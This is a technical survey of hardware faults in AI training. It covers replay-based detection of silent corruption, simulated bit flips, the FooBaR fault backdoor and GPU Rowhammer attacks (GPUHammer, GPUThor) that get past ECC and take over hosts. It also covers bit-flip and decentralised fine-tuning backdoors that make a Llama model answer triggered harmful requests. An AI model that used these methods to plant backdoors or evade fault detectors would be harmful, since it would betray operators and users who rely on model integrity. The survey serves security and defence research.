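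Replay avoids some of these problems by repeating the training steps during which something went wrong. SDCHunter restores a recent checkpoint, divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It then compares short fingerprints of the values that pass between successive parts of the model. A mismatch narrows the search to one group of machines. Operators remove that group and resume training within an hour, while a more detailed replay finds the defective GPU. Another ByteDance method, described by Lei and colleagues, groups the machines in two ways, replays the job on each group and looks for the machine that belongs to both failing groups.

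Replay needs the fixed order of operations described earlier. Zheng and colleagues say that fixing the order changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% in their system, far less than the slowdowns that other researchers measured for attention alone. They also had to fix how the chips combine their gradients, because a change in the network could otherwise alter it. They could not repeat the job on a smaller cluster, because the number of GPUs also affects the loss. In one comparison, going from 64 to 128 GPUs affected it more than a defective GPU did. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares runs bit by bit because loss and gradient size are too noisy to show where two runs diverged.

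Replay is still unreliable for very rare errors, so one replay without an error doesn't prove that a chip is healthy. Some of the confirmed GPUs produced a wrong value in every replay, but those with the rarest errors did so in only about one in 100 million. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect showed up in the loss in one of every 10,000 replays, finding the GPU with older replay methods would use about as much computing as three full training runs. Recording more intermediate values doesn't necessarily help, because it slows the chip and can make the errors less frequent.

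### Telling an accident from an attack

An attacker could plausibly blame a deliberate fault on a defective chip. Accidental errors include tiny changes in values, reversed signs, infinities and, in one case reported by Lei and colleagues, a single flipped bit in HBM that ECC neither corrected nor reported. Many accidental errors are hard to reproduce, so an error that doesn't recur on replay may still be an accident. Operators usually remove the machine, restore a checkpoint and continue, which destroys evidence. The machines in Ma and colleagues' study were due to be repaired and returned to service.

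Defective hardware would be a less plausible explanation if similar errors kept appearing on different machines. Every incident that Aegis confirmed recurred on the same GPU, and Meta's 37 interruptions came from seven servers. If errors kept affecting the same weights after the operator had replaced the machines, they would need another explanation, such as a software bug or an attack.

None of these studies measures how often tampering occurs, because they sort faults by component or symptom, not by whether someone caused them deliberately. A rare attack wouldn't be visible in the totals either. If accidental incidents are independent and a run has 11 on average, the number will typically vary by about three from one run to the next, so one deliberate fault would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

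## Simulated faults during training

Simulating faults lets researchers choose when and where they occur, which isn't possible with a defective machine. Researchers train a model on a healthy chip, use software to insert errors, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run without them. Most of these studies insert random faults to imitate accidents, but Breier and colleagues chose their faults as an attacker would.

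### Imitating a faulty chip

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on an L40S GPU. Their software restored each input immediately after the multiplication, so the fault corrupted the result but not the stored inputs. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights.

Xia and colleagues corrupted the results of individual operations instead. Each fault flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values, in one layer on one chip. The researchers trained two language models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. They measured how much the loss varied between repeated runs without faults, and counted only differences larger than that.

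Random bit flips may not resemble the errors that real defects cause. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) criticises earlier software tests for using hypothetical error patterns. It simulates the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and finds that errors can affect several bits at once and cluster in threads that run together.

Tyagi and colleagues studied training in a similar way. They simulated defects in the circuit design of the H100 and recorded over 6,000 error patterns. One defect corrupted small square patches of a matrix, always at the same bit, while another corrupted a whole row. They then inserted the patterns that had escaped the chip's error checks into 7,664 training runs of GPT-2, an older language model. They used versions with 124 million and 355 million weights, and ran the training on 16 real H100s, one of which acted as the faulty chip.

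### Which errors last

In the L40S experiments, Altenbernd and colleagues tested faults at eight bit positions in each of the 15 kernels that multiply matrices during a training step. Without faults, the 60-million-weight model had a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. Every combination of kernel and bit position left the model with different weights from the fault-free run, but most barely changed the loss. The loss clearly increased almost only with faults in the backward pass, which could raise the overall size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$.

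The damage also depended on how often the error occurred. For one sensitive kernel and bit, a fault at every step raised the loss to 7.38. A fault in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77, and one in a hundred raised it to 4.33. The effect disappeared at one in a thousand. All of these rates are far higher than those in real fleets. Duration mattered less. A fault lasting nine consecutive steps raised the loss to 4.35, while a fault in a single step had no measurable effect.

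The usual cap on gradient size prevented some of the worst damage. Without it, a single bad gradient made one of Adam's running averages infinite, and training stopped making progress. With the cap, an infinite gradient size reduces every finite gradient to zero, so Adam moves the weights using only its running averages from earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues expect that one faulty chip in a large run could waste a step's work on thousands of other chips this way, but they tested only one GPU.

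Errors in the forward pass are harder to judge from the loss. Xia and colleagues explain why errors in queries and keys persist even though they barely affect the loss at first. Attention turns its scores into proportions that add up to one, so even an enormous error can only make the model attend to the wrong words. The model then adds the result to the layer's original input, which dilutes the error further. The resulting numbers look normal even though the model has learned from the wrong associations.

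Xia and colleagues found that the effect of an error in the backward pass depended much less on its location than on the size of the gradients. Small gradients have more zeros among their exponent bits, so a random bit flip is more likely to enlarge them.

Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients one layer passes to the layer below often did serious damage, as did errors in the forward pass. Errors in the weight gradients, which are also computed in the backward pass, mostly corrected themselves. This is surprising because weight gradients change the model's parameters directly. They suggest that Adam's averaging smooths the error and that averaging across chips dilutes it. The second explanation is incomplete, since errors elsewhere also reach the shared weights through averaged gradients. Another likely reason is that a wrong weight gradient affects one matrix, while a wrong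 gradient passed downwards affects every layer below.

The other two studies don't contradict this result. Xia and colleagues inserted their backward errors into the gradients that pass between operations, and Altenbernd and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of gradient.

| Where the error enters | Effect on the loss at first | Effect at the end of training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Small | Largest in the forward pass | Xia and colleagues |
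| Normalisation | Large | Often lasts | Xia and colleagues |
| Values and feed-forward calculations | Large | Mostly fades | Xia and colleagues |
| Gradients passed to earlier layers | Often large | Often lasts | Xia and colleagues; Tyagi and colleagues |
| Weight gradients | Usually small | Usually small | Tyagi and colleagues |

Most of Tyagi and colleagues' runs survived even a permanent defect. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Runs without faults ended at 28.54. With FP16 and an error at every step, the median was 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192.4 or higher. Errors in up to 1% of steps made no clear difference, while errors in 5% or more did. Faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones.

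The number format strongly affected the outcome. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because faults hardly affect the models that survive, but FP8 models also crash most often. For an operator worried about tampering, a crash may be better than silent damage because it is visible. FP16 leaves the most room for damage that goes unnoticed.

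Some damage doesn't show up in perplexity. In the runs that Tyagi and colleagues classify as "gradual drift", the loss looked normal throughout while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. The larger model then did worse on two tests of language understanding. Ma and colleagues had also seen normal loss with drifting weights on real faulty machines, although most of their fine-tuned models performed about as well as usual.

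### Repairing a corrupted run

In Altenbernd and colleagues' defence, the program monitors the size of Adam's updates and repeats the training step if the size jumps suddenly. They tested it over 10,000 steps, with simulated faults about once every 100 steps in the two kernels where faults did the most damage.

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
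|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the defence, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With it, the loss returned to normal and training slowed by about 1%. However, the test favoured the defence because the researchers chose faults that cause large updates and switched them off while the step was repeating.

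Xia and colleagues combine three methods. The first calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, since errors there are hard to notice later. The second measures how much values grow as they pass through a layer on each chip and looks for a chip that differs from the rest. If either check raises an alarm, the third method repeats the step before the program updates the weights.

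The third method makes bit flips in the backward pass less harmful. The program multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before calculating the gradients, then divides the gradients by $2^{15}$ before using them. Without a fault, this scaling doesn't change the update. For example, BF16 stores a gradient of $2^{-17}$ with the exponent field 01101110. Flipping the fifth exponent bit from the right changes a 0 to a 1 and multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is $2^{-2}$ and its exponent field is 01111101. The same flip now changes a 1 to a 0 and divides the gradient by 65,536, so the error nearly removes one contribution instead of overwhelming the others. Scaling doesn't help with the top exponent bit, which is still 0, so flipping it still makes the gradient much larger.

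Xia and colleagues tested the combined defence on six A100s by training two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, from random weights. Each run had 813 faults over 814 steps. When each fault produced ten wrong values, perplexity rose by 4.04 on Llama and 5.43 on Qwen without the defence, and by almost nothing with it. When each fault produced 100,000 wrong values, unprotected training failed completely, while the protected models' perplexity ended about 0.17 above normal. The defence slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen.

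The defence often missed individual errors. It caught every error in the queries and keys, but when each fault changed ten values, it caught only 43% of all forward-pass faults on the Llama model and 41% on the Qwen model. When each fault changed 100,000 values, it caught 86% and 78%. The missed errors seem to have done little harm, since the protected models still ended close to normal.

Xia and colleagues also tested their version of Altenbernd and colleagues' detector. With ten wrong values per fault, the detector reduced the rise in perplexity on the Llama model only from 4.04 to 2.49. It slowed training by 12.1%, compared with the 1% its designers had measured. The comparison uses Xia and colleagues' own faults and implementation, so it probably favours their method. Their models were also at a very early stage of training, since the reported changes in loss and perplexity imply a normal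 perplexity of roughly 230.

All these repairs assume that the error won't recur in the same way. A permanent defect could produce the same wrong answer twice, and so could an attacker who repeats the fault. Neither team tested faults designed to evade its detector.

### Choosing the faults

FooBaR, the attack by Breier and colleagues, uses faults to control what a network learns. It targets the ReLU, a simple function that many networks apply to each neuron's weighted sum:

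$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The attacker makes the chip skip an instruction so that the function outputs zero whatever the input. Earlier laboratory work used a laser to produce this kind of fault in a trained network. Breier and colleagues assume that an attacker can also produce it during training, and can see the training data but not change it.

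The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker picks a target class, such as the digit 8. During training, whenever an 8 passes through the network, the attacker forces selected ReLUs in one layer to zero. The network learns to associate that pattern of zeros with an 8. The attacker does this for only half of the 8s, chosen at random, so the network also learns to recognise normal ones.
2. After training, the attacker obtains the weights of the affected neurons, for instance by measuring signals that the device leaks while it runs. The attacker then looks for an image $x$ that makes all those neurons output zero without a fault. For each affected neuron $j$, with weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$ (a constant added to the sum), the image must satisfy

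$$w_j \cdot x + b_j \le 0.$$

3. The attacker gives the image to the finished network, which classifies it as an 8.

The conditions in the second stage are linear, so standard software can solve them quickly. An all-black image would nearly satisfy them when the biases are small, but a defender could easily block it. Breier and colleagues therefore also required most of their images to resemble an icon, such as a small picture of a plane. A defender has no fixed trigger pattern to look for, because the attacker can start from many different pictures.

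The researchers tested the attack only on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The main network had three hidden layers with 128, 64 and 32 neurons, and the faults affected the first layer. They trained 100 infected networks, one for each combination of ten target digits and ten shares of faulted neurons, from 10% to 100%. They then tried to make 12 images for each network, but 34 of the 1,200 sets of conditions had no solution.

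The attack succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts with as few as 25 faulted neurons. That is about 20% of the layer's 128 neurons, although the paper's text at one point calls it 10%. One of the paper's captions correctly gives 10% as about 12 neurons. The infected networks classified 96.9% to 98% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with about 97.3% for a network trained without the attack, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not have noticed it.

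The second network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image. Its five filters each fed 20% of the 980 ReLUs under attack. The researchers tried only the digit 8 as a target.

| Share of ReLUs faulted | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 97% |
| 20% | 66% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 97% |
| 60% | No image satisfied the conditions | 96% |
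| 80% | No image satisfied the conditions | 97% |
| 100% | No image satisfied the conditions | 95% |

More faults strengthen the association with the target digit, but they also add conditions on the pixels. Because the filters overlap, each pixel has to satisfy several conditions at once, and with too many faults these conditions conflict.

Breier and colleagues propose a test for an owner who doesn't trust the machine that trained a network. The owner makes a set of images the way the attacker would and gives them to the network. If the network puts a large share of them in one class with high confidence, the owner should retrain it. The test takes less than an hour on a laptop.

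The published results only partly support this test. In nine out of ten trials on clean networks, the most common class received between a third and two-thirds of the images. In the tenth, which assumed faults in all 128 neurons, one class received every image, so the owner would have to rely on confidence alone. But the confidence figures are hard to interpret, because the winning class out of ten must have a probability of at least 10%, yet nine of the ten reported averages are lower. The owner must also guess which neurons the attacker chose, which would be much harder in a large network.

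The attack itself has greater limits. Breier and colleagues only simulated the faults, by replacing ReLU outputs in a program they ran on a laptop, and the networks were tiny by modern standards. They did not solve the conditions for deeper layers, where those conditions are no longer linear. Retraining the network without faults also removes the attacker's ability to fool it.

A physical version would need very precise control. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so faulting 25 neurons for half of one digit's images means forcing neuron outputs to zero about 75,000 times in every pass through the data. Accelerators usually process many images at once, so each fault would have to affect the right neurons for the right image without affecting any others.

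### From random damage to a chosen result

Simulating random faults shows how much error training can tolerate before the model gets worse, but it provides little evidence about whether someone could plant a particular behaviour. FooBaR shows that an attacker who controls the location and timing of each fault could do this in principle, but it does not show that anyone can achieve such control on a training accelerator.

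Faults that an attacker chooses may also be harder to notice. Zero is a normal output for a ReLU, so a detector that looks for unusually large values or updates would probably miss a fault that sets the output to zero. Repeating the calculation would reveal the fault if the check covered the affected operation and the fault didn't occur again.

FooBaR would not transfer easily to current language models. Many of them, including the Llama and Qwen designs that Xia and colleagues tested, use a smooth function called SiLU instead of a ReLU. A ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input, while SiLU does so only for an input of zero, so many fewer inputs would reproduce the attacker's pattern. The attacker would also have to express the solution as words, which can't vary continuously the way a pixel's brightness can.

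Apparently no paper published in 2025 or 2026 simulates an attack that uses chosen hardware faults to control what a language model learns during training. Most recent work on bit flips in language models concerns the weights of models that are already trained. *TFL* (2026), for example, aims to make precise changes to a model's answers. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants backdoors in models that control robots, also without any training. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025) covers training in a system where many devices send updates to a central server. It estimates whether those updates could flip bits in the server's memory but does not flip any, and it tests an image model (MobileNetV3) and a speech model (QuartzNet) rather than language models.

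*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent attack on language-model training, though it involves no hardware fault. The attack targets fine-tuning in which different participants hold different layers of a model. In the experiment, four participants, one of them malicious, held the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B between them. The attacker first trained a private copy to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger word, changing only the layers it controlled. While the participants fine-tuned the shared model on financial questions, the attacker repeatedly added a small part of that change to its own layers.

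The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, while a model fine-tuned without the attack answered about 20%. The attacked model learned the financial material almost as well as the other model. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker added the whole change at the start, rather than making small changes in a consistent direction, safety training erased it.

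A hardware attacker would find this hard to copy, because the malicious participant could set more than 200 million weights to exact values, whereas the faults in FooBaR can only force an output to zero. Ersoy and colleagues also describe a cruder attack from 2024, in which a participant reversed the signs of activations and sent random noise in place of gradients. That is closer to what a hardware fault might do, but it only made the model worse, and an operator could detect it from the loss.

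## Bit flips induced in GPU memory

An ordinary program can use Rowhammer to cause real faults in GPU memory, without a laser or physical access. Rowhammer gives an attacker far less control than FooBaR assumes, but it is improving quickly. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the number of bits that researchers could flip on one model of graphics card grew about 7,000-fold.

### How repeated access flips a bit

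GDDR and HBM are types of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the rows are grouped into larger blocks called banks. To read one value, the memory opens the whole row and copies it into a buffer. Each opening makes a little charge leak in nearby rows. If a program opens the same row often enough, a nearby cell's charge changes so much that its bit flips. An attacker can therefore flip bits in a victim's row without reading or writing that row, by repeatedly opening one close to it.

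DRAM cells lose charge over time, so GDDR6 memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. A Rowhammer attack repeatedly activates rows to disturb cells in a neighboring row, and it must flip a bit before that row is refreshed. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured how many activations this takes on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. The weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations.

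Modern memory chips have a defence called target row refresh, which tracks rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers open other rows as decoys to keep it from tracking the rows used in the attack. But a bank can open only a limited number of rows between refreshes, so opening more decoys weakens the attack.

### What ECC can and can't repair

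ECC is the next defence. As a simplified example of how it works and where it fails, suppose the memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

| Bits flipped in 0000 | Memory reads | What ECC does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the closest valid pattern |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error it can't repair, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
| Three | 0111 | "Repairs" the value to 1111, which is wrong |

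Real memory uses far fewer extra bits, but codes of this type have the same limits. They repair one flip, detect two and can mistake three flips for one. Nvidia doesn't publish the details of its code, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the errors they caused on an A6000 that the card protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of ECC.

If they are right, even some double flips should go undetected. A code with 8 check bits can correct every single flip and detect every double flip in at most $2^7 = 128$ bits, including the check bits, but 16 bytes of data plus their check byte make 136 bits.

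### The first flips on a GPU

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. With ECC off, it flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an A6000. Six changed from 0 to 1, which increases a floating-point number's magnitude if the bit is in its exponent.

The researchers then used four of these flips against image classifiers. The attacker's program and the victim's took turns on the same GPU, as they might on a shared cloud machine. The attacker freed a piece of memory containing a weak cell, waited for the victim's program to store its weights there, and flipped the bit in that cell.

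Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight. Flipping that bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. One of these flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Across five models, the same flip reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%. The two flips that hit mantissa bits changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but after only eight attempts the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average. The researchers moved the victim's data by a random distance for each attempt so that the flip hit a different weight. The attack therefore didn't depend on finding one particular weight, so it doesn't show that an attacker can control a model precisely.

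None of the flips could reach the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight. The published tests used FP16 and FP32, but BF16 is probably as vulnerable as FP16 because both formats are two bytes long and have their top exponent bit next to the sign.

Nvidia responded in July 2025 by recommending system-level ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Lin and colleagues agreed that ECC would stop their attack and measured its overhead on an A6000. ECC used about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 GB, and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. Machine-learning inference benchmarks ran 3% to 10% slower, but the slowdown for training may differ.

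### From flipped bits to control of the computer

In April 2026, three independent teams showed that bit flips can give an attacker access to the memory of both the GPU and the CPU, as well as damage a model. Their attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory. A flip in the right entry can direct the attacker's program to memory that belongs to someone else. If that memory holds another part of the page tables, the attacker can rewrite that part and gain access to the rest of the GPU's memory and then the CPU's.

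An attacker who controls the host computer in this way could edit training data, weights or checkpoints directly, so they would not have to rely on random bit flips, which are a poor way to change a model.

The IOMMU is the main protection for the CPU's memory. It limits which parts of that memory a device such as a GPU can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the IOMMU off. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims reports that the GDDRHammer team recommended turning it on, and that no one had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. However, GPUBreach took control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

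All three attacks still produced few flips. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, GeForge averaged 2.2 flips per bank on an A6000, GPUBreach 5.6 and GDDRHammer 94.8. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives GDDRHammer a higher average of 129 per bank.

The number of flips matters because ECC fails only when several land in the same protected block. A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes. If $n$ flips fall at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is roughly

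$$\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

| Attack and card | Flips per GB, ECC off | Expected double flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, A6000 | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GeForge, A6000 | 18 | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach, A6000 | 45 | 0.00002 |
| GDDRHammer, A6000 | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor, A6000 | 114,488 | 98 |
| GPUThor, A5000 | 377,552 | 1,062 |

The estimate fits the measurements. GPUThor tested four banks and found 106 double flips per GB on the A6000 and 1,224 per GB on the A5000, only slightly more than expected by chance.

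Accounts of the April attacks disagree on how well ECC worked. Sims reports that ECC could only slow GDDRHammer, while Lin and colleagues say that ECC stopped every attack before theirs. At GDDRHammer's rate, the formula gives an attacker who searched all 48 GB of an A6000 about a one-in-five chance of finding a double flip. ECC was therefore an effective defence in practice, but its safety margin was no longer large.

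### Getting past ECC

GPUThor, which appeared in August 2026, removed that margin. Earlier GPU attacks opened decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor opens the damaging rows much more often. This is harder to do on a GPU than on a CPU because the GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same data. Lin and colleagues found how to prevent this merging and worked out when the memory's own defence acts. Together, these changes made the attack up to 6.6 times as intense.

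The tests ran for 24 hours on each of four banks in four workstation cards, with ECC off. The cards produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per GB, approaching the 550,000 from a leading attack on CPU memory. Taking over the host from an A6000 took just over a minute, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

Across the four cards, the flips included 387 pairs and two triples within single 16-byte blocks. Both triples and 306 of the pairs were on the A5000. The researchers counted these pairs and triples with ECC off, to estimate how many errors ECC would fail to repair. They tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable it. Other customers of that provider would also have been unable to follow Nvidia's advice to enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended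 against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that these errors occurred with ECC on, and that the attack took over the host from all four cards in that state.

With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent miscorrection in four banks. On this type of GPU, an uncorrectable error stops every program and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour, and a cloud machine can take 20 minutes to recover from each, so the card would be unavailable for almost a quarter of the time. A training job on it would also lose any work since its last checkpoint.

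The silent miscorrection worked as in the toy example. Three bits flipped in one block. The ECC treated the result as a single-bit error and flipped a fourth bit, and the program continued with the wrong data.

Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take over the host computer. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to complete the attack if the IOMMU was off. The attack using the silent miscorrection worked even when the IOMMU was on. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

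This result shows that ECC alone doesn't protect an A6000, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could silently change a chosen weight. The researchers found only one silent miscorrection in half a gigabyte of memory. To exploit such an error, an attacker would need the victim to store the weight in exactly the right place, and the change would have to be useful to the attacker.

Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web, the notice advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, warned that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. It told operators to start with shared machines and GDDR6 cards, and to check that the IOMMU was restricting access.

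A lasting fix needs new hardware. Stronger ECC could handle several flips in one block but would use more memory and bandwidth. Memory chips could also count how often each row is opened and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, so attackers could no longer use decoy rows to overwhelm a tracker with limited capacity. The Next Web reports that the researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, but its release is unconfirmed.

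### Error counts as a warning

ECC also helps operators notice an attack, because Nvidia GPUs count the errors they correct. A sudden increase could mean that someone is hammering the memory, since an attacker looking for a double or triple flip will usually cause many single flips in the process. Operators don't get this count if ECC is off.

Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. With ECC off, GPUThor found about 1,500 new flips an hour on the A6000, so an attack at a similar rate could reach that limit within hours. An operator who checked only for recent increases might then see nothing unusual. The count also includes silent miscorrections, which the ECC records as successful repairs, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the data is right.

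Uncorrectable errors leave clearer evidence. The GPU replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset, but each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 used them all within 18 hours of hammering and was flagged as eligible for warranty replacement. The operator would notice the problem but might return the card as defective without suspecting an attack. A careful attacker can also avoid this signal. In the four-day search, the researchers located the individual bits of a double or triple flip separately, without triggering an uncorrectable error.

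Error counts are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for identifying the cause. If the errors stop when a customer's program leaves a machine and reappear on the next machine that runs it, an attack is a much more likely cause than a defective card.

### Faults from voltage and clock changes

Someone with physical access can instead briefly disturb a chip's supply voltage or clock. A recent case involved the GA100, the processor die in Nvidia's A100 training accelerator. Nvidia also sold this die in the CMP 170HX, a cheaper card for mining cryptocurrency, with much of its memory and processing power disabled.

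TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher who publishes as Kate briefly disturbed the voltage of the card's GPU die while the card was starting up. This let her change fuses that Nvidia had locked to keep the card's configuration permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that nine of her cards then had 80 GB of working memory and another had 64 GB.

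The fault defeated a hardware lock on a die used for training, but it didn't alter a calculation or a model. An attacker can restart a card and try again until such a fault succeeds. To change a particular value during training, an attacker would have to cause a fault at the right moment in a continuous stream of calculations without crashing the chip. FooBaR would need tens of thousands of such faults.

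### What the flips would mean for training

GPUHammer reports accuracy results only for inference. GPUThor reports flip counts, crashes and control of the host, and these results don't depend on what the victim is running. A training job on a vulnerable card could crash or fall under an attacker's control like any other program.

The effect of a single flip on a training run is harder to predict because it depends on which of the 16 bytes kept for each weight the flip hits. A random flip has a one-in-two chance of hitting Adam's running averages and a one-in-four chance of hitting the master copy, where an error lasts.

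Only one in 32 bits of the master copy is the top exponent bit, so a random flip has a one in 128 chance of causing the largest kind of lasting error in a weight. The operator would almost certainly notice an error that large. Random flips could disrupt training this way, but to make a lasting, subtle change, the attacker would have to choose both the weight and the bit. The demonstrations of backdoors planted by flipping bits are attempts at this kind of control.

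The attacker also needs access to the same GPU as the victim. According to Lin and colleagues, programs on a time-shared card typically take turns of about a quarter of a second. That is many times longer than the interval between memory refreshes, and the victim's data stays in memory while the attacker's program runs. But two Nvidia features prevent the attacker from reaching another customer's data this way. One divides a GPU's memory so that customers don't share banks, and the other, confidential computing, reserves whole GPUs for one customer. Even with no other customers on the machine, an untrusted program could try to take over the host.

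The vulnerable cards also have too little memory for the largest training runs. At 16 bytes per weight, an A6000 can hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with at most 3 billion weights, before counting activations. This is another reason fine-tuning is a more realistic target.

### What the negative results on HBM establish

Most large training runs use HBM, and neither Toronto study found a flip in it. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, which has HBM2e. GPUThor caused none on an A30, which has the older HBM2, or on several cards with newer types of GDDR6 or with GDDR6X. According to The Next Web, Nvidia also reported no flips on HBM2e cards with GPUThor's method.

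These failures show that the existing attacks don't simply carry over to HBM, but HBM isn't necessarily immune. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which Rowhammer flipped bits in HBM2 chips after a row was opened about 20,000 times. The A100 may need more openings than an A6000, or it may have a defence that these attacks can't evade. HBM2e also has ECC inside the memory chip, which can repair single flips before they are visible outside the chip.

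The A30 test covered only 1 GB of the card's 24 GB. If flips were scattered at random at an average of three per GB, the chance of finding none in 1 GB would be

$$e^{-3} \approx 5\%.$$

So the test suggests that rates much above three flips per GB are unlikely, at least for this attack on this card. It can't rule out a lower rate. Even three flips per GB would mean 72 on the whole card, and GPUHammer ruined an image model with a single flip.

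Lin and colleagues didn't test the GPUThor attack on an A100. They reason in their paper that the A100 uses the same class of ECC as the A6000, so a triple flip could cause a silent error there too and let an attacker take over the host. This is plausible, but it assumes that someone can cause a triple flip on an A100. The Next Web repeats another outlet's claim that the takeover can still work on A100s, which the evidence doesn't establish.

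Neither study reports a test on an H100 or a B200, which many recent training runs use. The HBM3 and HBM3e memory in these GPUs also has built-in ECC. Lin and colleagues expect that enough flips in one block could still defeat it, because researchers have already defeated similar protection in this way on DDR5, a type of CPU memory.

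## Backdoors planted by flipping bits during fine-tuning

DeepVenom (Cai et al., 2024) is the clearest demonstration so far of a hardware fault during training that leaves a lasting backdoor. It used Rowhammer to flip chosen bits in a computer's memory while the computer fine-tuned an image classifier. The method builds on simpler attacks that change a finished model in memory.

### Backdoors in finished models

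*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping a single bit. The attacker picks a weight in the last layer, which sets how much one neuron's output contributes to the score for one class. In the paper's example, the weight is 0.75, and flipping its lowest exponent bit doubles it to 1.5. The attacker then designs a trigger, a pattern that raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10 when it appears in an image.

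| Amount added to the class's score | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image (neuron output 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Image with the trigger (neuron output 10) | 7.5 | 15 |

The flip barely affects how the model handles an ordinary image but doubles the effect of the trigger. Across four image datasets, the model put an average of 99.6% of images with the trigger in the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on quantized models, which store their weights as small whole numbers.

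On real hardware, the attacker also needs a memory cell that flips in the right place. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, estimated the chance of finding one. An operating system hands out memory in pages of 4 KB, or 32,768 bits. An attacker can influence which page the victim's weights occupy, but not where each weight falls within it. If each page has $n$ weak cells among its $S$ bits, the chance that at least one of $N$ pages has weak cells in all $k$ required positions is roughly

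$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{n}{S}\right)^k\right)^N.$$

With 34 weak cells per page and 32,768 pages (128 MB), the attacker is almost certain to find a page with a weak cell at one chosen bit position, but has only about a 3% chance of finding one with weak cells at two chosen positions. The paper's own count of 381,962 weak cells in 128 MB amounts to only about 12 per page, which reduces the chance for two bits to 0.4%.

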